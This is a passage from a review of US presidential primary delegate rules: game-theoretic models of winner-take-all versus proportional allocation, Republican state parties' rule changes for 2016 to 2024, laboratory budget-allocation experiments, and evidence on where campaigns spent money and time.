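An example with three equal states shows the same trade-off as the nine-voter table. Suppose candidate A's margin in each state is equally likely to be anything from a 100-point loss to a 100-point win. If all three states divide their delegates by vote share, 63.5% of each state's voters get their preferred candidate on average. If one state switches to winner-take-all, its figure rises to 68.8% and the figure for the other two falls to 58.3%. If a second state switches, all three are at 62.5%, and they stay there if the third follows.

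When there are many states, a state gains much more by switching to winner-take-all alone than it loses when every state switches. A state's influence is measured here by how far the average share of satisfied voters exceeds 50%. With the same spread of margins, Kikuchi and Koriyama's formulas imply that a state that abandons proportional division on its own increases its influence by about half. If every state does so, each ends up with about 13% less influence than it had at the start.

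"All states lose" here means that some other set of rules would make every state better off. Ordinary proportional division may not be that set. Kikuchi and Koriyama give an example with Florida, New York and Wyoming, which had 29, 29 and 3 electoral votes. Under winner-take-all, any two of the three make a majority, so voters in each state get their preferred candidate 62.5% of the time. If all three divide their votes proportionally, the figure rises to 66.6% in the two large states but falls to 51.7% in Wyoming. All three can reach 63.5%, but only if the large states give up most of their weight by each splitting 26 votes evenly between the candidates and dividing only the other three by vote share.

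When there are enough states, the interests of large and small ones no longer conflict. If results are independent and neither candidate has an advantage, every state is better off when all use proportional division than under any other shared rule. Calculations for the 50 states and the District of Columbia in an earlier version of the work, Kikuchi and Koriyama's *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2019), also support proportional division.

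No state has a reason to adopt proportional rules first, so Kikuchi and Koriyama recommend a mechanism that commits all states to them at once. The Democratic Party's national rules already do this by requiring proportional division and penalising any state that abandons it. The Republican Party does so only in part, by banning early winner-take-all contests.

The two models appear to disagree about lopsided states, where Wainer and Gelman see a case for proportional division and Kikuchi and Koriyama do not. The difference is in what a state is trying to achieve. If 70% of its voters support one candidate, winner-take-all pleases most of them by helping that candidate, but it gives rivals little reason to campaign there. In a close state, winner-take-all can both help the candidate the state prefers and attract campaigning. When a party adopts it for a race that nobody expects to be close,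 the party is more likely trying to help the favourite.

### What state parties have done

General elections fit the prediction well. All but two states give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner. In 2004, only 34.1% of Colorado voters approved a proposal to divide the state's electoral votes proportionally.

This explanation fits primaries less well. In 2016, Republican state parties were free to choose winner-take-all for contests held on or after March 15, but only nine contests used the pure form, according to a 2023 count by Josh Putnam of Frontloading HQ (his 2016 count was ten). Those nine accounted for 391 delegates, nearly 16% of the total. In 2020, 19 contests used it, accounting for 764 delegates, almost 30% of the total.

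These counts understate the models' success. The models have only two candidates, and in a two-candidate race, a rule that gives every delegate to anyone with more than half the vote is the same as winner-take-all. By Putnam's count, six states in 2016 and 12 in 2020 combined such a rule with a single statewide pool of delegates. Counting these as winner-take-all brings the total to 15 of 56 states and territories in 2016 and 31 in 2020.

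Hybrid rules therefore need their own category in any statistical test. In *Without Rhyme or Reason?*, Ross, Cann and Burt (2018) noted how little was known about why Republican state parties choose the rules they do. They proposed classifying the rules as winner-take-all, fully proportional or mixed, and considered whether the choice might depend on a state's ideology, its size and the number of states voting on the same day.

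Under the two game models, a state's size should not affect its choice of rule, because winner-take-all is the best choice for any state with less than half of the delegates. A crowded primary date should make winner-take-all more attractive, since more states are competing for the candidates' attention. Neither model includes ideology, but it could matter if parties write their rules to help a particular kind of candidate.

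State parties also change their rules less often than the models imply. Putnam found that between 51% and 53% of Republican delegates came from states with hybrid rules in each of the four nomination seasons from 2008 to 2020. He offers two reasons: party leaders find it hard to predict a year ahead which candidate a change will help, and they worry that any change will look like favouritism.

In Kikuchi and Koriyama's model, a state chooses winner-take-all without knowing which candidate its voters will prefer, so uncertainty about who will benefit is no reason to avoid it. If party leaders keep their current rules because of that uncertainty, they are probably thinking more about candidates than about their state's influence.

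In the clearest cases, rule changes favored a particular candidate. Ohio Republicans switched to pure winner-take-all for 2016 with their governor, John Kasich, in mind, and he won the primary. For 2020, when President Trump was seeking renomination against token opposition, Republicans in 30 states and territories changed their rules. Massachusetts raised its threshold, the share of the vote a candidate needs to win delegates, from 5% to 20% and added a 50% winner-take-all trigger. Of the 26 states that could set a threshold, 18 chose the maximum of 20%, compared with ten of 31 in 2016.

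Three senior Trump campaign officials took credit for working with state parties on rule changes to limit primary opponents' influence on the choice of delegates, according to *Trump campaign touts Republican rule changes aimed at unified 2020 convention* (Gibson and Holland, 2019). The officials denied that they feared a challenge, and one told reporters that the changes did not come "from a position of weakness" (The Washington Times, 2019). Putnam, writing for the Center for Politics, saw the aim as an easy renomination and a united party for the general election. He also noted that several states had cancelled primaries or caucuses in 2004 and 2012, when earlier presidents sought renomination, often to save money.

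There was hardly a contest to campaign in, so a wish for more attention from candidates cannot explain much of this wave. Lobbying by a national campaign also explains why so many states moved at once. In the models of competition between states, the advantage of winner-take-all shrinks as more states adopt it, so states should try to avoid widespread adoption. A front-runner benefits from every additional state that adopts it, and so has a reason to organise that adoption.

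### Colorado's retreat

Colorado Republicans show how far a state party can go under the national limits. In March 2019, with a new presidential primary due on Super Tuesday, the party replaced a rule that divided delegates among candidates with at least 15% of the vote. The new rule bound the whole delegation to whoever finished first. Putnam described the proposal as an attempt to streamline delegate selection and did not mention any request from the Trump campaign.

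The change would have cut Colorado's delegates in half, because the primary fell before March 15. On September 21, ten days before the deadline for state rules, the party's central committee replaced it. The new rule gave every delegate to a candidate with at least half the vote, and otherwise divided them among candidates with 20% or more. It also restored full winner-take-all for any year when the primary came late enough.

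Frontloading HQ judged that these thresholds nearly guaranteed Trump the entire delegation. The national penalty changed the rule's wording but probably didn't affect the 2020 result. The provision for later primaries is harder to explain as a favour to Trump, and suggests that some in the party preferred winner-take-all for its own sake.

### California's majority rule

California Republicans faced a similar problem in 2023. Their standing rule, district-level winner-take-all, was not allowed for a primary on March 5, 2024, and they would have lost half of their 169 delegates by keeping it. The party first considered giving two delegates in each of 52 congressional districts to the leader and one to the runner-up, and dividing the remaining 13 by the statewide vote. On July 29 its executive committee instead chose to award all 169 delegates to a candidate who won more than half of the statewide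 vote. If nobody did, the party would divide them by vote share, with no minimum share needed to qualify.

Many news reports compared this with the old district-level system, which let a candidate with little money target a few favourable districts. Putnam objected that the old system was never a realistic option for 2024 and that the fair comparison was with the party's temporary 2020 rule. That rule had the same trigger but also a 20% threshold.

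The table applies the three rules to the polling average reported in Stars and Stripes (2023), with Trump at 49% and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, at 23%. It then adds two points to Trump's share and leaves DeSantis's unchanged. It assumes Trump finishes first and DeSantis second in every district.

| Rule | Trump 49%, DeSantis 23% | Trump 51%, DeSantis 23% |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal for 2024 | 110 to 55 | 111 to 55 |
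| Rule used in 2020 | 115 to 54 | 169 to 0 |
| Rule adopted for 2024 | 83 to 39 | 169 to 0 |

Under the adopted rule, two more points would bring Trump 86 delegates. But if he fell just short of a majority, this rule would give him fewer delegates than either of the other two rules, and a smaller lead over DeSantis. A party that wanted only to help Trump could have kept the 2020 rule, which would have served him at least as well in either case.

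The missing threshold therefore suggests another motive. In Frontloading HQ's *Newly adopted California Republican delegate allocation rules offer clear benefits* (2023), Putnam described its absence as the state party's gamble that more candidates would campaign in California if even a small share of the vote earned delegates. The 50% trigger might also attract spending, both from Trump to reach it and from his rivals to keep him below it. Jessica Millan Patterson, the state party's chair, said the change would encourage candidates "to spend real time campaigning in our state". Putnam doubted the gamble would work in such an expensive state, and a group supporting DeSantis cut back its canvassing there after the party adopted the rules.

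The Trump campaign clearly played a part in California's rule change. *Trump, DeSantis will rally California Republicans after party changed primary rules* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reported that Trump's advisers had persuaded the state party to make the change and that party leaders had chosen a plan the campaign backed. After the vote, the campaign welcomed the winner-take-all provision and mocked DeSantis's allies, who had tried to stop it. In *Trump team changes obscure GOP rules in hopes of clinching presidential nomination* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), senior adviser Chris LaCivita later said the campaign's general approach was to argue for winner-take-all rules and, where it could not get them, for dividing delegates in proportion to the statewide vote. California's rule combines these two methods.

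The lobbying's effect is less certain. The party had to replace its standing rule anyway, and it had used the same trigger in 2020, though it had Trump in mind then too. Rival campaigns offered little competition. The founder of the group supporting DeSantis said the group's effort on delegate rules was "almost zero", and Ben Ginsberg, a veteran Republican lawyer, said only the Trump campaign had done the hard work of talking to state parties.

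Clayton Henson, who worked on the campaign's political team, gave both motives in the same interview. State parties wanted to be "more important in the primary", he said, and the resulting rules favoured the front-runner. Henson had an interest in presenting the changes as the parties' own wish, but his explanation is plausible because a campaign can more easily persuade a state party to adopt a rule if the party also expects to gain influence from it.

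On balance, the wish to help a favoured candidate explains when state Republican parties moved towards winner-take-all better than the wish to increase the state's influence. States have an incentive to vote as a bloc in every election, but the largest recent shift came when an incumbent's campaign was asking for it. Influence probably matters more for the details of the rules, as in California, and for making it easy for parties to agree to the campaign's request.

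The 2028 race should help separate the two motives, because the Constitution bars Trump from a third term. If state parties mainly want influence, they will probably keep their winner-take-all rules and triggers even without a clear front-runner. If they mainly want to help a favourite, some will probably return to lower thresholds and proportional division, unless another candidate replaces Trump as the favourite before they settle their rules in 2027.

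## Laboratory experiments on dividing a budget across contests

Spending models are hard to test on real campaigns because nobody outside a campaign knows its full budget, how it values each state, or whether it wants delegates or only the nomination. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the budget, the prizes and the goal, and can compare players' choices directly with the equilibrium prediction. Players usually receive tokens, divide them among several prizes and earn money under rules that everyone knows.

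### Unequal prizes under two goals

The most direct test of whether a candidate's goal changes spending is a 2017 experiment by Duffy and Matros. The players were 144 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, who played in pairs and changed opponents at random. In each round, both players simultaneously divided 120 tokens among four prizes. A player who put x tokens on a prize against an opponent's y won it with probability x / (x + y), the simplest contest success function.

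For 20 rounds, players earned the value of every prize they won, like delegate-maximising candidates. For another 20, a player who won more than half of the total value received 100 points and the other received nothing, so players had the same goal as win-maximising candidates. Half of the sessions reversed the order.

Half the players competed for prizes worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 points, and the other half for prizes worth 45, 25, 20 and 10. In equilibrium, players who want points spend in proportion to each prize's value, while those who want a majority spend according to its Banzhaf power. With the 35-30-25-10 prizes, any two of the three larger ones make a majority, so the smallest is worthless to players who want a majority. With the 45-25-20-10 prizes, a player who loses the largest needs all three of the others, so the prize worth 10 matters as much as the prize worth 25.

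| Prize values | Goal | Predicted tokens | Average tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Points | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Points | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |

The smallest prize provides the clearest comparison because it was worth 10 points throughout. Players who wanted points spent about the same on it whatever the other prizes were worth. Players who wanted a majority spent 4.3 tokens on it when it could never decide the result and 18.9 when it could. Neither splitting tokens evenly nor dividing them in proportion to the prizes' values would produce that difference.

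Individual choices were much less orderly than the averages. Players who wanted a majority put nothing on the worthless prize only 43% of the time. They also spent more on the prize worth 30 than on those worth 35 and 25, although all three were equally useful for winning a majority. Duffy and Matros suggest that players may have expected their rivals to go for the largest or the smallest of the three.

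Players' choices were further from equilibrium when the goal was to win a majority, probably because working out how often a prize will be decisive is harder than dividing tokens by value. Practice made little difference, except that players gradually spent less on the worthless prize. Most of the change in their behaviour came as soon as the goal changed.

Duffy and Matros also found that the equilibrium plan was still the best reply to the average bids. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because under this formula a player's best reply hardly changes when a rival departs slightly from equilibrium. Small mistakes also cost very little, so players had little financial reason to place the last few tokens correctly. In the 35-30-25-10 contest, a player who wanted points and used the equilibrium plan against the average bids would expect 50.2 points instead of 50, a gain worth about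 five cents. For a player who wanted a majority, the gain would be 1.6 points, or about 32 cents.

### One large prize and several small ones

Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues (2015), in *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, used the harsher rule of the original Colonel Blotto game, in which whoever spends more on a prize wins it. In their experiment, 148 University of Nottingham undergraduates played 45 rounds in fixed pairs. In each round, the two players simultaneously divided 120 tokens each among the prizes, and whoever won most of the total value earned £0.50.

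In equilibrium, players must randomise, but on average they put more than a proportional share of their tokens on the large prize. The table compares that prediction with what players did. It also shows how often they used a minimal winning plan, which puts tokens on just enough prizes to win and none on the rest.

| Prize values | Players | Large prize's share of total value | Predicted share of tokens | Observed share of tokens | Minimal winning plans, predicted | Minimal winning plans, observed |
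|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 46 | 33% | 33% | 35% | 7% | 42% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 52 | 40% | 50% | 42% | 6% | 32% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50 | 43% | 58% | 49% | 8% | 31% |

Players gave the large prize clearly more than its proportional share only in the contest with five prizes, and even then they gave it much less than its equilibrium share. Some of the excess may be because the screen always listed the large prize first. When all three prizes were equal, players slightly favoured the first one, though this bias had faded by the last 15 rounds.

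The 42% average in the 2-1-1-1 contest combines very different plans, although it is close to proportional spending. Players most often put either almost nothing or about two-thirds of their tokens on the large prize. Typical choices were 80 tokens on the large prize and 40 on one small prize, or 40 on each of the three small ones.

Both are minimal winning plans, which fail if the player loses a single targeted prize. They are also easy to exploit. If a rival facing three equal prizes picks two at random and puts 60 tokens on each, a player who bids 61, 58 and 1 wins two-thirds of the time. Players seem to have partly learned this. Over the 45 rounds, they bid on every prize more often, and in the two contests with a large prize they ended up doing so about as often as the equilibrium requires. Players who varied their plans more from round to round also won more often.

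In *An experimental investigation of simultaneous multi-battle contests with strategic complementarities*, Deck, Sarangi and Wiser (2017) also found that players favored particular winning combinations. Their game was based on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Players competed for all the regions at once, and spending affected their chance of winning each one. The combination of regions they held determined the overall winner.

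In games with only a few regions, average behaviour largely matched the theory, but individual players often pursued one specific winning combination of regions, which the theory does not predict. They did the same in games with more regions, for which nobody had worked out an equilibrium.

Anbarci and colleagues describe the symmetric version of this game as an Electoral College contest in which players have no fixed budget. The game only loosely resembles a primary season, because a region's value in Hex depends on which other regions a player holds, whereas a candidate can add delegates from any state to delegates from any other. Still, the experiment suggests that the highest-bid-wins rule was not the only reason for the minimal winning plans in Montero and colleagues' contests. Campaigns may also find it natural to choose one path to a majority and neglect every state outside it.

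### Proportional spending as strategy or habit

Proportional spending is the equilibrium for delegate-maximising candidates in several models, but people may also choose it without thinking strategically. Anbarci and colleagues call it arguably the most obvious rule of thumb in these games. They cite a 2012 experiment by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in which the prizes were equal, so proportional spending meant an even split. Players who chose the even split decided quickly, which suggests it was the first idea that came to mind. Arad and Rubinstein treated it as the starting point for someone who has not yet considered what rivals will do.

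A player who thinks one step further can beat an even split. With six equal prizes, each going to the highest bidder, a player with 120 tokens who bids 24 on five and nothing on the sixth wins five prizes against a rival who bids 20 on each. As Montero and colleagues note, Arad and Rubinstein's players made a single choice, which was then matched against everyone else's. The result therefore reflects players' first thoughts rather than what they do after practice.

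When prizes are equal, an even split is also a proportional one, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two habits. Duffy and Matros used unequal prizes, which make the difference visible. An even split would have put 30 tokens on each prize, but players who wanted points spent only eight or nine on the smallest, so few of them can have been splitting their tokens evenly.

Those players may have been following a proportional habit or a strategy, which are hard to tell apart because both lead to the same bids when players want points. When players want a majority, the bids differ, and the average bids were closer to equilibrium than to proportional spending. In the 35-30-25-10 contest, dividing tokens in proportion to value would also have lowered a player's chance of beating an equilibrium opponent from 50% to 45.7%.

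Players who wanted points also consistently erred in the other direction, spending too much on the largest prize and too little on the smallest. *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests* reports a similar tendency under the same kind of chance-based rule. Players spent more than the equilibrium amount on prizes that stood out, and more so when a prize stood out for its value than for its label.

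A campaign that spends too much in large states could be making this ordinary mistake. The 3/2's rule predicts the same pattern for a different reason, so the pattern alone is poor evidence for the rule.

The even split is therefore a plausible first guess, but habit does not explain most of what players did once the prizes were unequal and they had a clear goal. The evidence that players acted strategically is strongest where chance reduces the effect of spending. In Montero and colleagues' all-or-nothing contests, by contrast, the equilibrium is so complex that calculating it required a high-performance computer, and players used simpler plans.

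### Overspending and fighting on after a loss

In the experiments by Duffy and Matros and by Montero and colleagues, players had to use all their tokens, so they could not overspend. Players who can keep what they do not spend tend to do worse by the theory's standards.

Mago and Sheremeta (2018), in *New Hampshire Effect*, tested the predictions of Klumpp and Polborn's model that winning the first of several contests gives a player an advantage and that players spend less when contests are held in turn than when they are held at once. They found evidence of the advantage, but players spent significantly more in sequential contests than in simultaneous ones, mainly because they overspent at every stage of the sequence. The experiment supports the idea that early wins can bring momentum even without voters or donors, but it casts doubt on the claim that spreading a primary season over several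 months saves money.

*Multi-battle contests* (Mago and Sheremeta, 2016) describes an earlier experiment whose results departed even more clearly from theory. The highest bidder won each contest, and a player needed two wins out of three. When the contests are held in sequence, theory predicts that players will bid heavily in the first and nothing afterwards. If two equally placed players reached a deciding contest, their combined bids would, on average, equal the value of the prize. A player who loses the first contest therefore has nothing to gain by catching up.

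In practice, players bid too little in the first contest and too much in the later ones, so play often continued to a third contest. Total bids were similar whether the contests took place in turn or all at once, and higher than predicted in both cases. According to Montero and colleagues, who cite a 2012 version of the study, when all three contests took place at once, players bid on only two of them 35% of the time, although the equilibrium requires a bid on each.

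Mago and Sheremeta found that two factors together could account for the bids in the 2016 study: players enjoy winning for its own sake, and they reason only a few steps ahead about what their rivals will do. To explain the higher spending in the 2018 study, they proposed enjoyment of winning and the sunk cost fallacy (the tendency to continue because one has already invested), and they reported evidence for both.

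Enjoyment of winning can explain why players overspend, but in Klumpp and Polborn's model with three contests, they still spend less when the contests take place in turn than when they take place together. If each contest won brings satisfaction worth a tenth of the prize, total spending rises from 0.64 to 0.79 of the prize when the contests take place in turn, and from 0.75 to 0.90 when they take place together. The sunk cost fallacy could make spending higher in the sequence, because only there do players have earlier spending to justify when they decide what to do next.

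Real candidates who stay in after losing Iowa and New Hampshire may do so because their strongest states come later, as in Strumpf's model, or because they want delegates to bargain with at the convention. Neither reason applies when the contests are identical and only the overall winner receives a prize. The laboratory results suggest that some candidates would stay in too long even without such reasons, but they cannot show how common this is among professional campaigners.

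### No voters and no divided prizes

The stakes in these experiments were small. Duffy and Matros's players earned $25 on average for a 90-minute session, and those in Montero and colleagues' experiment earned £11.25 for about the same time. A presidential campaign can afford expert advice and has far more reason to avoid mistakes, but it cannot practise the same contest 45 times or see exactly what its rival spent after each round.

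Most players faced one opponent with the same budget. Montero and colleagues cite earlier experiments with unequal budgets and report that players responded to the difference roughly as the theory predicts. But two-player contests leave out much of what happens early in a primary season, when several candidates may split the same voters and each must decide whether to withdraw.

The experiment also has no voters. Tokens directly determine a player's chance of winning, and nobody donates to an early winner or changes their opinion of one. The advantage that Mago and Sheremeta found comes only from the players' own incentives and psychology, so momentum in a real race could be much stronger.

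These experiments gave each whole prize to one player, which is their most serious limitation for comparing delegate rules. Researchers have seldom compared this with dividing prizes between players, although Mago and Sheremeta cite work by Cason, Masters and Sheremeta on winner-take-all and proportional prizes.

Duffy and Matros's design could be changed slightly to test a proportional rule by giving each player a share of every prize equal to their share of the tokens spent on it, instead of a chance to win the whole prize. Players who wanted points should then spend as before. In the contest with prizes of 45, 25, 20 and 10 points, players who wanted a majority should switch from spending 60, 20, 20 and 20 tokens to spending 54, 30, 24 and 12, because any other division would lose to a rival who spent in proportion to the prizes.

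## Where candidates have spent money and time

Campaign records can fill a gap in the laboratory evidence, because real candidates compete both in states that divide their delegates and in states that give them all to the winner. *Following the Rules?* (Ridout, Rottinghaus and Hosey, 2009) is the most direct test of whether candidates treat the two kinds of state differently. It analyzes advertising and candidate visits in the 2004 and 2008 nomination races using multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is linked to an outcome while holding the others constant.

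Three features of a state's contest helped predict where candidates advertised and travelled: the number of delegates at stake, whether the state held a primary or a caucus, and whether its delegate rule was largely proportional or winner-take-all. How much money a candidate had also mattered. Ridout and colleagues called their findings some of the first empirical evidence that a state's delegate rule influences how candidates use their resources. They were somewhat surprised that the delegate rule mattered at all, since the rules had become more alike within each party.

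### When winner-take-all should attract spending

In the models, winner-take-all rules do not always attract candidates. The table shows how many delegates one more point of the vote is worth on average. It extends the earlier comparison of the two rules, in which two candidates compete for 50 delegates and the final vote share has a standard deviation of five points around the forecast.

| Forecast | Winner-take-all | Proportional |
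|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 55% to 45% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 60% to 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 65% to 35% | 0.04 | 0.5 |

A regression that estimated a single effect from equal numbers of these four kinds of state would suggest that winner-take-all makes a point of the vote three and a half times as valuable, which is not true of any of them. Similarly, the average effect could be zero even if winner-take-all strongly attracted candidates to close states and deterred them just as strongly from lopsided ones.

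Ridout and colleagues also found that the rules influenced frontrunners and long shots somewhat differently, as one would expect from the same arithmetic. Suppose a candidate has 20% of the vote in a state where the leader has 50%. Another point would gain the candidate almost nothing under winner-take-all but half a delegate under proportional division, if the candidate is above any threshold. A candidate who is level with the leader would gain much more by targeting a winner-take-all state. Frontrunners should therefore favour close winner-take-all states, while long shots should favour proportional ones or ignore delegates and seek publicity.

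The political scientist Paul-Henri Gurian had been studying this division since 1986, partly with Audrey Haynes. Allman (2010) summarises the results in *Where Would Anyone Rather Be Than Des Moines in December?*, a thesis that Gurian supervised. Gurian separated "big shots", who already had substantial support in polls, fundraising or earlier primaries, from "long shots", who were struggling to get it. When primaries were spread over several months, long shots went after momentum and big shots went after delegates.

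Big shots still campaigned hard in early states, but they could survive losing there. A long shot who lost early usually had no money left to compete for delegates elsewhere. The models, which assume that candidates maximise delegates, therefore describe only big shots, and only after the opening contests.

Allman contrasts this with John Kessel's 1992 argument that every candidate begins by seeking media attention and that the survivors turn to delegates later. If Gurian is right, delegate rules should influence where well-funded candidates spend from the start, but if Kessel is right, the rules should have little effect on anyone's spending until the field has narrowed.

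*Primaries versus caucuses* (1993) found that candidates put much more money into primaries than into caucuses. Candidates' goals of winning delegates and media coverage explained more of this gap than differences in campaign style or in the kind of voters who take part. Winner-take-all rules could similarly appear to attract spending if the states that use them also happened to be large or heavily covered, even though candidates were responding to the number of delegates or the coverage.

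### Separating the rule from everything else

Contests with different delegate rules usually differ in other ways too. In 2008 every Democratic contest divided its delegates proportionally, while Republicans mostly used winner-take-all, according to FairVote's *If You Proportionally Allocate, They Will Come*. Any comparison of the two parties therefore also reflects their different candidates and the different lengths of their races. Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama competed until June, while the race among John McCain, Mitt Romney and their rivals was effectively over in February.

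Comparing states within one party avoids this problem, but in Ridout and colleagues' study of 2004 and 2008 it leaves only a few candidates in a single race. President George W. Bush had no serious Republican rival in 2004, so the 2008 Republican race was the only contested one in which states used different delegate rules.

In Republican races since 2012, a state's delegate rule has depended partly on when it votes, because the party has barred winner-take-all from early contests. Suppose candidates care only about timing and spend $6 million in each of ten early states and $2 million in each of 20 late ones. All the early states are proportional, and half the late ones are winner-take-all. The average proportional state then gets $4 million and the average winner-take-all state $2 million, although the rule has had no effect. A regression can correct for this by comparing states that vote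 at about the same time, but there are few such comparisons in any one year.

Total spending in a state also depends on how many candidates are still running. Eight candidates who each spend $1 million in an early state spend more in total than two who each spend $3 million in a late one. The field can shrink quickly. Allman notes that the six leading Democrats of 2004 were down to two within three weeks of the New Hampshire primary.

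Differences in advertising prices also make spending hard to compare across states. An advertisement costs more in New York than in Iowa, so a campaign that runs the same number in both will appear to favour New York. A visit takes about the same amount of a candidate's time in any state, so visits are a useful check on spending figures.

Spending records can also mislead about which state a candidate was targeting. *Local Economic Gains from Primary Election Spending* (Lessem and Urban, 2015) used campaigns' expense reports for 2004 and 2008 and found that states with primaries typically received between half a million and 19 million dollars over an election cycle. But if a campaign had a California company produce an advertisement for Iowa, the cost could count as spending in California. Television advertising records are hard to assign to a single state because a media market can cover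 parts of several. A candidate who buys time on Boston stations to reach New Hampshire also pays to reach Massachusetts.

The closeness of a race is probably the hardest factor to measure. The final margin is a poor guide to what a campaign expected, and heavy spending may have made the race close. Polls taken before the spending began would be a better measure, but pollsters survey many primary states rarely or late.

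States that change their rule while keeping their date are an imperfect test of the rule's effect, because state parties often change the rule with a candidate in mind. Ohio Republicans adopted winner-take-all for 2016 to help their governor, John Kasich, but his rivals had a reason to avoid his home state under any rule.

It might be better to compare the two parties in the same state on the same day, when prices and timing are identical. Florida in 2008 shows how much party rules can matter. The state moved its primary to January against both parties' wishes. The Democratic National Committee refused to count the result, and the Democratic candidates agreed not to campaign there, as Lessem and Urban recount. The Republican candidates did campaign, although their party had cut Florida's delegation in half. This shows that candidates pay attention to the rules when the stakes are large enough,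 though the rules in this case were penalties rather than methods of dividing delegates.

### The pull of early states

Evidence that timing influences spending is much stronger. Campaign strategists were planning around timing by 1974, when Hamilton Jordan wrote a memo for Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign. Allman quotes Jordan's list of three major factors: the relative size of the state delegations, the order of the contests and the campaign's own strategy. Jordan did not list how states divided their delegates, perhaps because Democrats were about to ban statewide winner-take-all. He warned that a candidate who picked and chose among the early primaries would lose delegates and risk "being lost in the crowd".

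In the 1980 Republican race, George H. W. Bush and Ronald Reagan each spent about three-quarters of their campaign budgets in states that voted before March 31, according to figures from Michael Malbin cited by Klumpp and Polborn. Those states had considerably less than a fifth of the delegates, so both candidates spent more than 12 times as much per delegate there as in the rest of the country.

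This is strong evidence against the simplest model of states voting in turn. Both men had accepted public funding, which capped their total spending, so it is reasonable to treat their budgets as fixed. Candidates trying to maximise delegates on a fixed budget would have put less than a fifth of their money into the early states. The early states naturally get a somewhat larger share when a race ends before the last states vote, but Bush stayed in until late May.

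Rice (1982), in *The Determinants of Candidate Spending in Presidential Primaries*, found that candidates spent most in states with early primaries and large numbers of delegates. Federal law at the time limited how much candidates could spend in each state, so records from the period probably understate how much they wanted to spend in Iowa and New Hampshire.

Travis Ridout and Brandon Rottinghaus used data on visits and advertising from 2000 and 2004 to compare the effects of a primary's timing and a state's number of delegates. Timing mattered more, according to Washington State University's *Early primaries would boost states’ impact* (2008). Ridout and Rottinghaus estimated that Arizona, with the same number of delegates, could expect 27 candidate visits if it voted within ten days of New Hampshire but only 18 if it waited until 30 days after. Voting on the same day as neighbouring states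 made no difference to how often candidates came.

Candidates focus on early states partly for the publicity. New Hampshire has about 0.4% of the US population, but its 1984 primary received almost 20% of the season's coverage on the three main television networks and in the *New York Times*, according to figures that Klumpp and Polborn cite.

Another reason is that later voters respond to early results. The economists Brian Knight and Nathan Schiff estimated this response for 2004 by tracking how daily polls moved after each state voted. In their working paper, they estimated that early voters had up to 20 times as much influence over the choice of nominee as later voters, according to Brown University's *Early Voters Hold Most Power in Primaries, Say Brown Economists* (2007). They lowered the figure to up to five times in the version published in 2010.

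Even the lower figure would justify far more spending in early states than their delegate counts alone would. Knight and Schiff also found that late voters gave more weight to the first results than to those just before their own vote. A campaign therefore has more reason to spend in Iowa than in a state that votes a week before Super Tuesday. They predicted that if every state had voted on one day, John Kerry would have won the most delegates but not a majority. If states other than Iowa and New Hampshire had voted first, John Edwards might have won the nomination. These simulations hold the candidates' campaigns fixed, although a different calendar would surely have changed where the candidates spent.

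In 2004 Howard Dean spent so much money in Iowa and New Hampshire, both of which he lost, that his campaign could not pay its staff afterwards, as Klumpp and Polborn recount. In 1984, by contrast, Gary Hart followed an upset victory in New Hampshire by winning Florida and coming close in Alabama and Georgia with practically no campaign in any of the three, according to Allman. Hart's result is consistent with support carrying over from one state to the next. The models with fixed budgets and no carry-over cannot explain it.

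Allman cites research by Goldstein, who found in 1979 that candidates rising in the polls raise more money and losing candidates raise less. Diana Mutz later found exceptions among candidates with very loyal followings, such as Jesse Jackson and Pat Robertson, whose donations could increase when they were losing. Aldrich's feedback between money and success therefore describes most candidates, but it may not apply to those with committed donors.

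### Facebook advertising in 2020

The 2020 primaries offer unusually detailed evidence on when campaigns spent money, because Facebook published the approximate cost of each political advertisement and the states where users saw it. *Evolution of Digital Advertising Strategies during the 2020 US Presidential Primary* (Brodnax and Sapiezynski, 2020) analysed nearly 600,000 advertisements by 26 campaigns, from January 2019 to Super Tuesday on March 3, 2020. Every Democratic contest that year used the same proportional rule, so differences in delegate rules cannot explain any pattern in the timing of Democratic spending.

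For each campaign, they divided a state's share of the Facebook budget by its share of the population. A value of 1 means the campaign spent in proportion to population. They then estimated how this ratio changed if the state voted in February or on Super Tuesday, was a swing state in general elections, or was the candidate's home state. Their estimates imply the following ratios for non-swing states.

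| Type of state | Budget share divided by population share |
|---|---|
| Votes after Super Tuesday | 0.81 |
| Votes on Super Tuesday | 0.52 |
| Votes in February | 4.11 |
| Candidate's home state, votes after Super Tuesday | 7.22 |

Campaigns spent about five times as much per resident in the four February states (Iowa, New Hampshire, Nevada and South Carolina) as in states voting after Super Tuesday, and about eight times as much as in Super Tuesday states. The February states had nearly 4% of the country's population and nearly 4% of the pledged delegates, so the comparison would be much the same per delegate.

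Up to the first week of February, the states voting that month received 15 to 18 times as much spending as their populations would suggest. After Iowa voted, campaigns stopped advertising there and concentrated on the remaining February states. Super Tuesday states received significantly more only in the last two weeks before they voted. Brodnax and Sapiezynski conclude that campaigns focus on whichever contests come next.

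This is hard to reconcile with candidates dividing a fixed budget among all the remaining states in proportion to their delegates. Such candidates would have put money into California well before February, because Super Tuesday, when California voted, had by far the most delegates of any date. The pattern fits better with candidates who expect early results to decide whether they will have the money and support to compete later.

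Home-state spending had less to do with winning votes. In January 2019, more than a year before anyone voted, campaigns spent nine times as much in candidates' home states as they would have if they had spent in proportion to population. Home-state spending peaked again in June, shortly before the first debates. One way to qualify was to attract 65,000 donors, including at least 200 in each of 20 states, and candidates could find donors most easily where people already knew them. Campaigns did not use television this way in 2008 or 2012. The party's debate rules may have affected where campaigns spent early digital money more than its delegate rules did.

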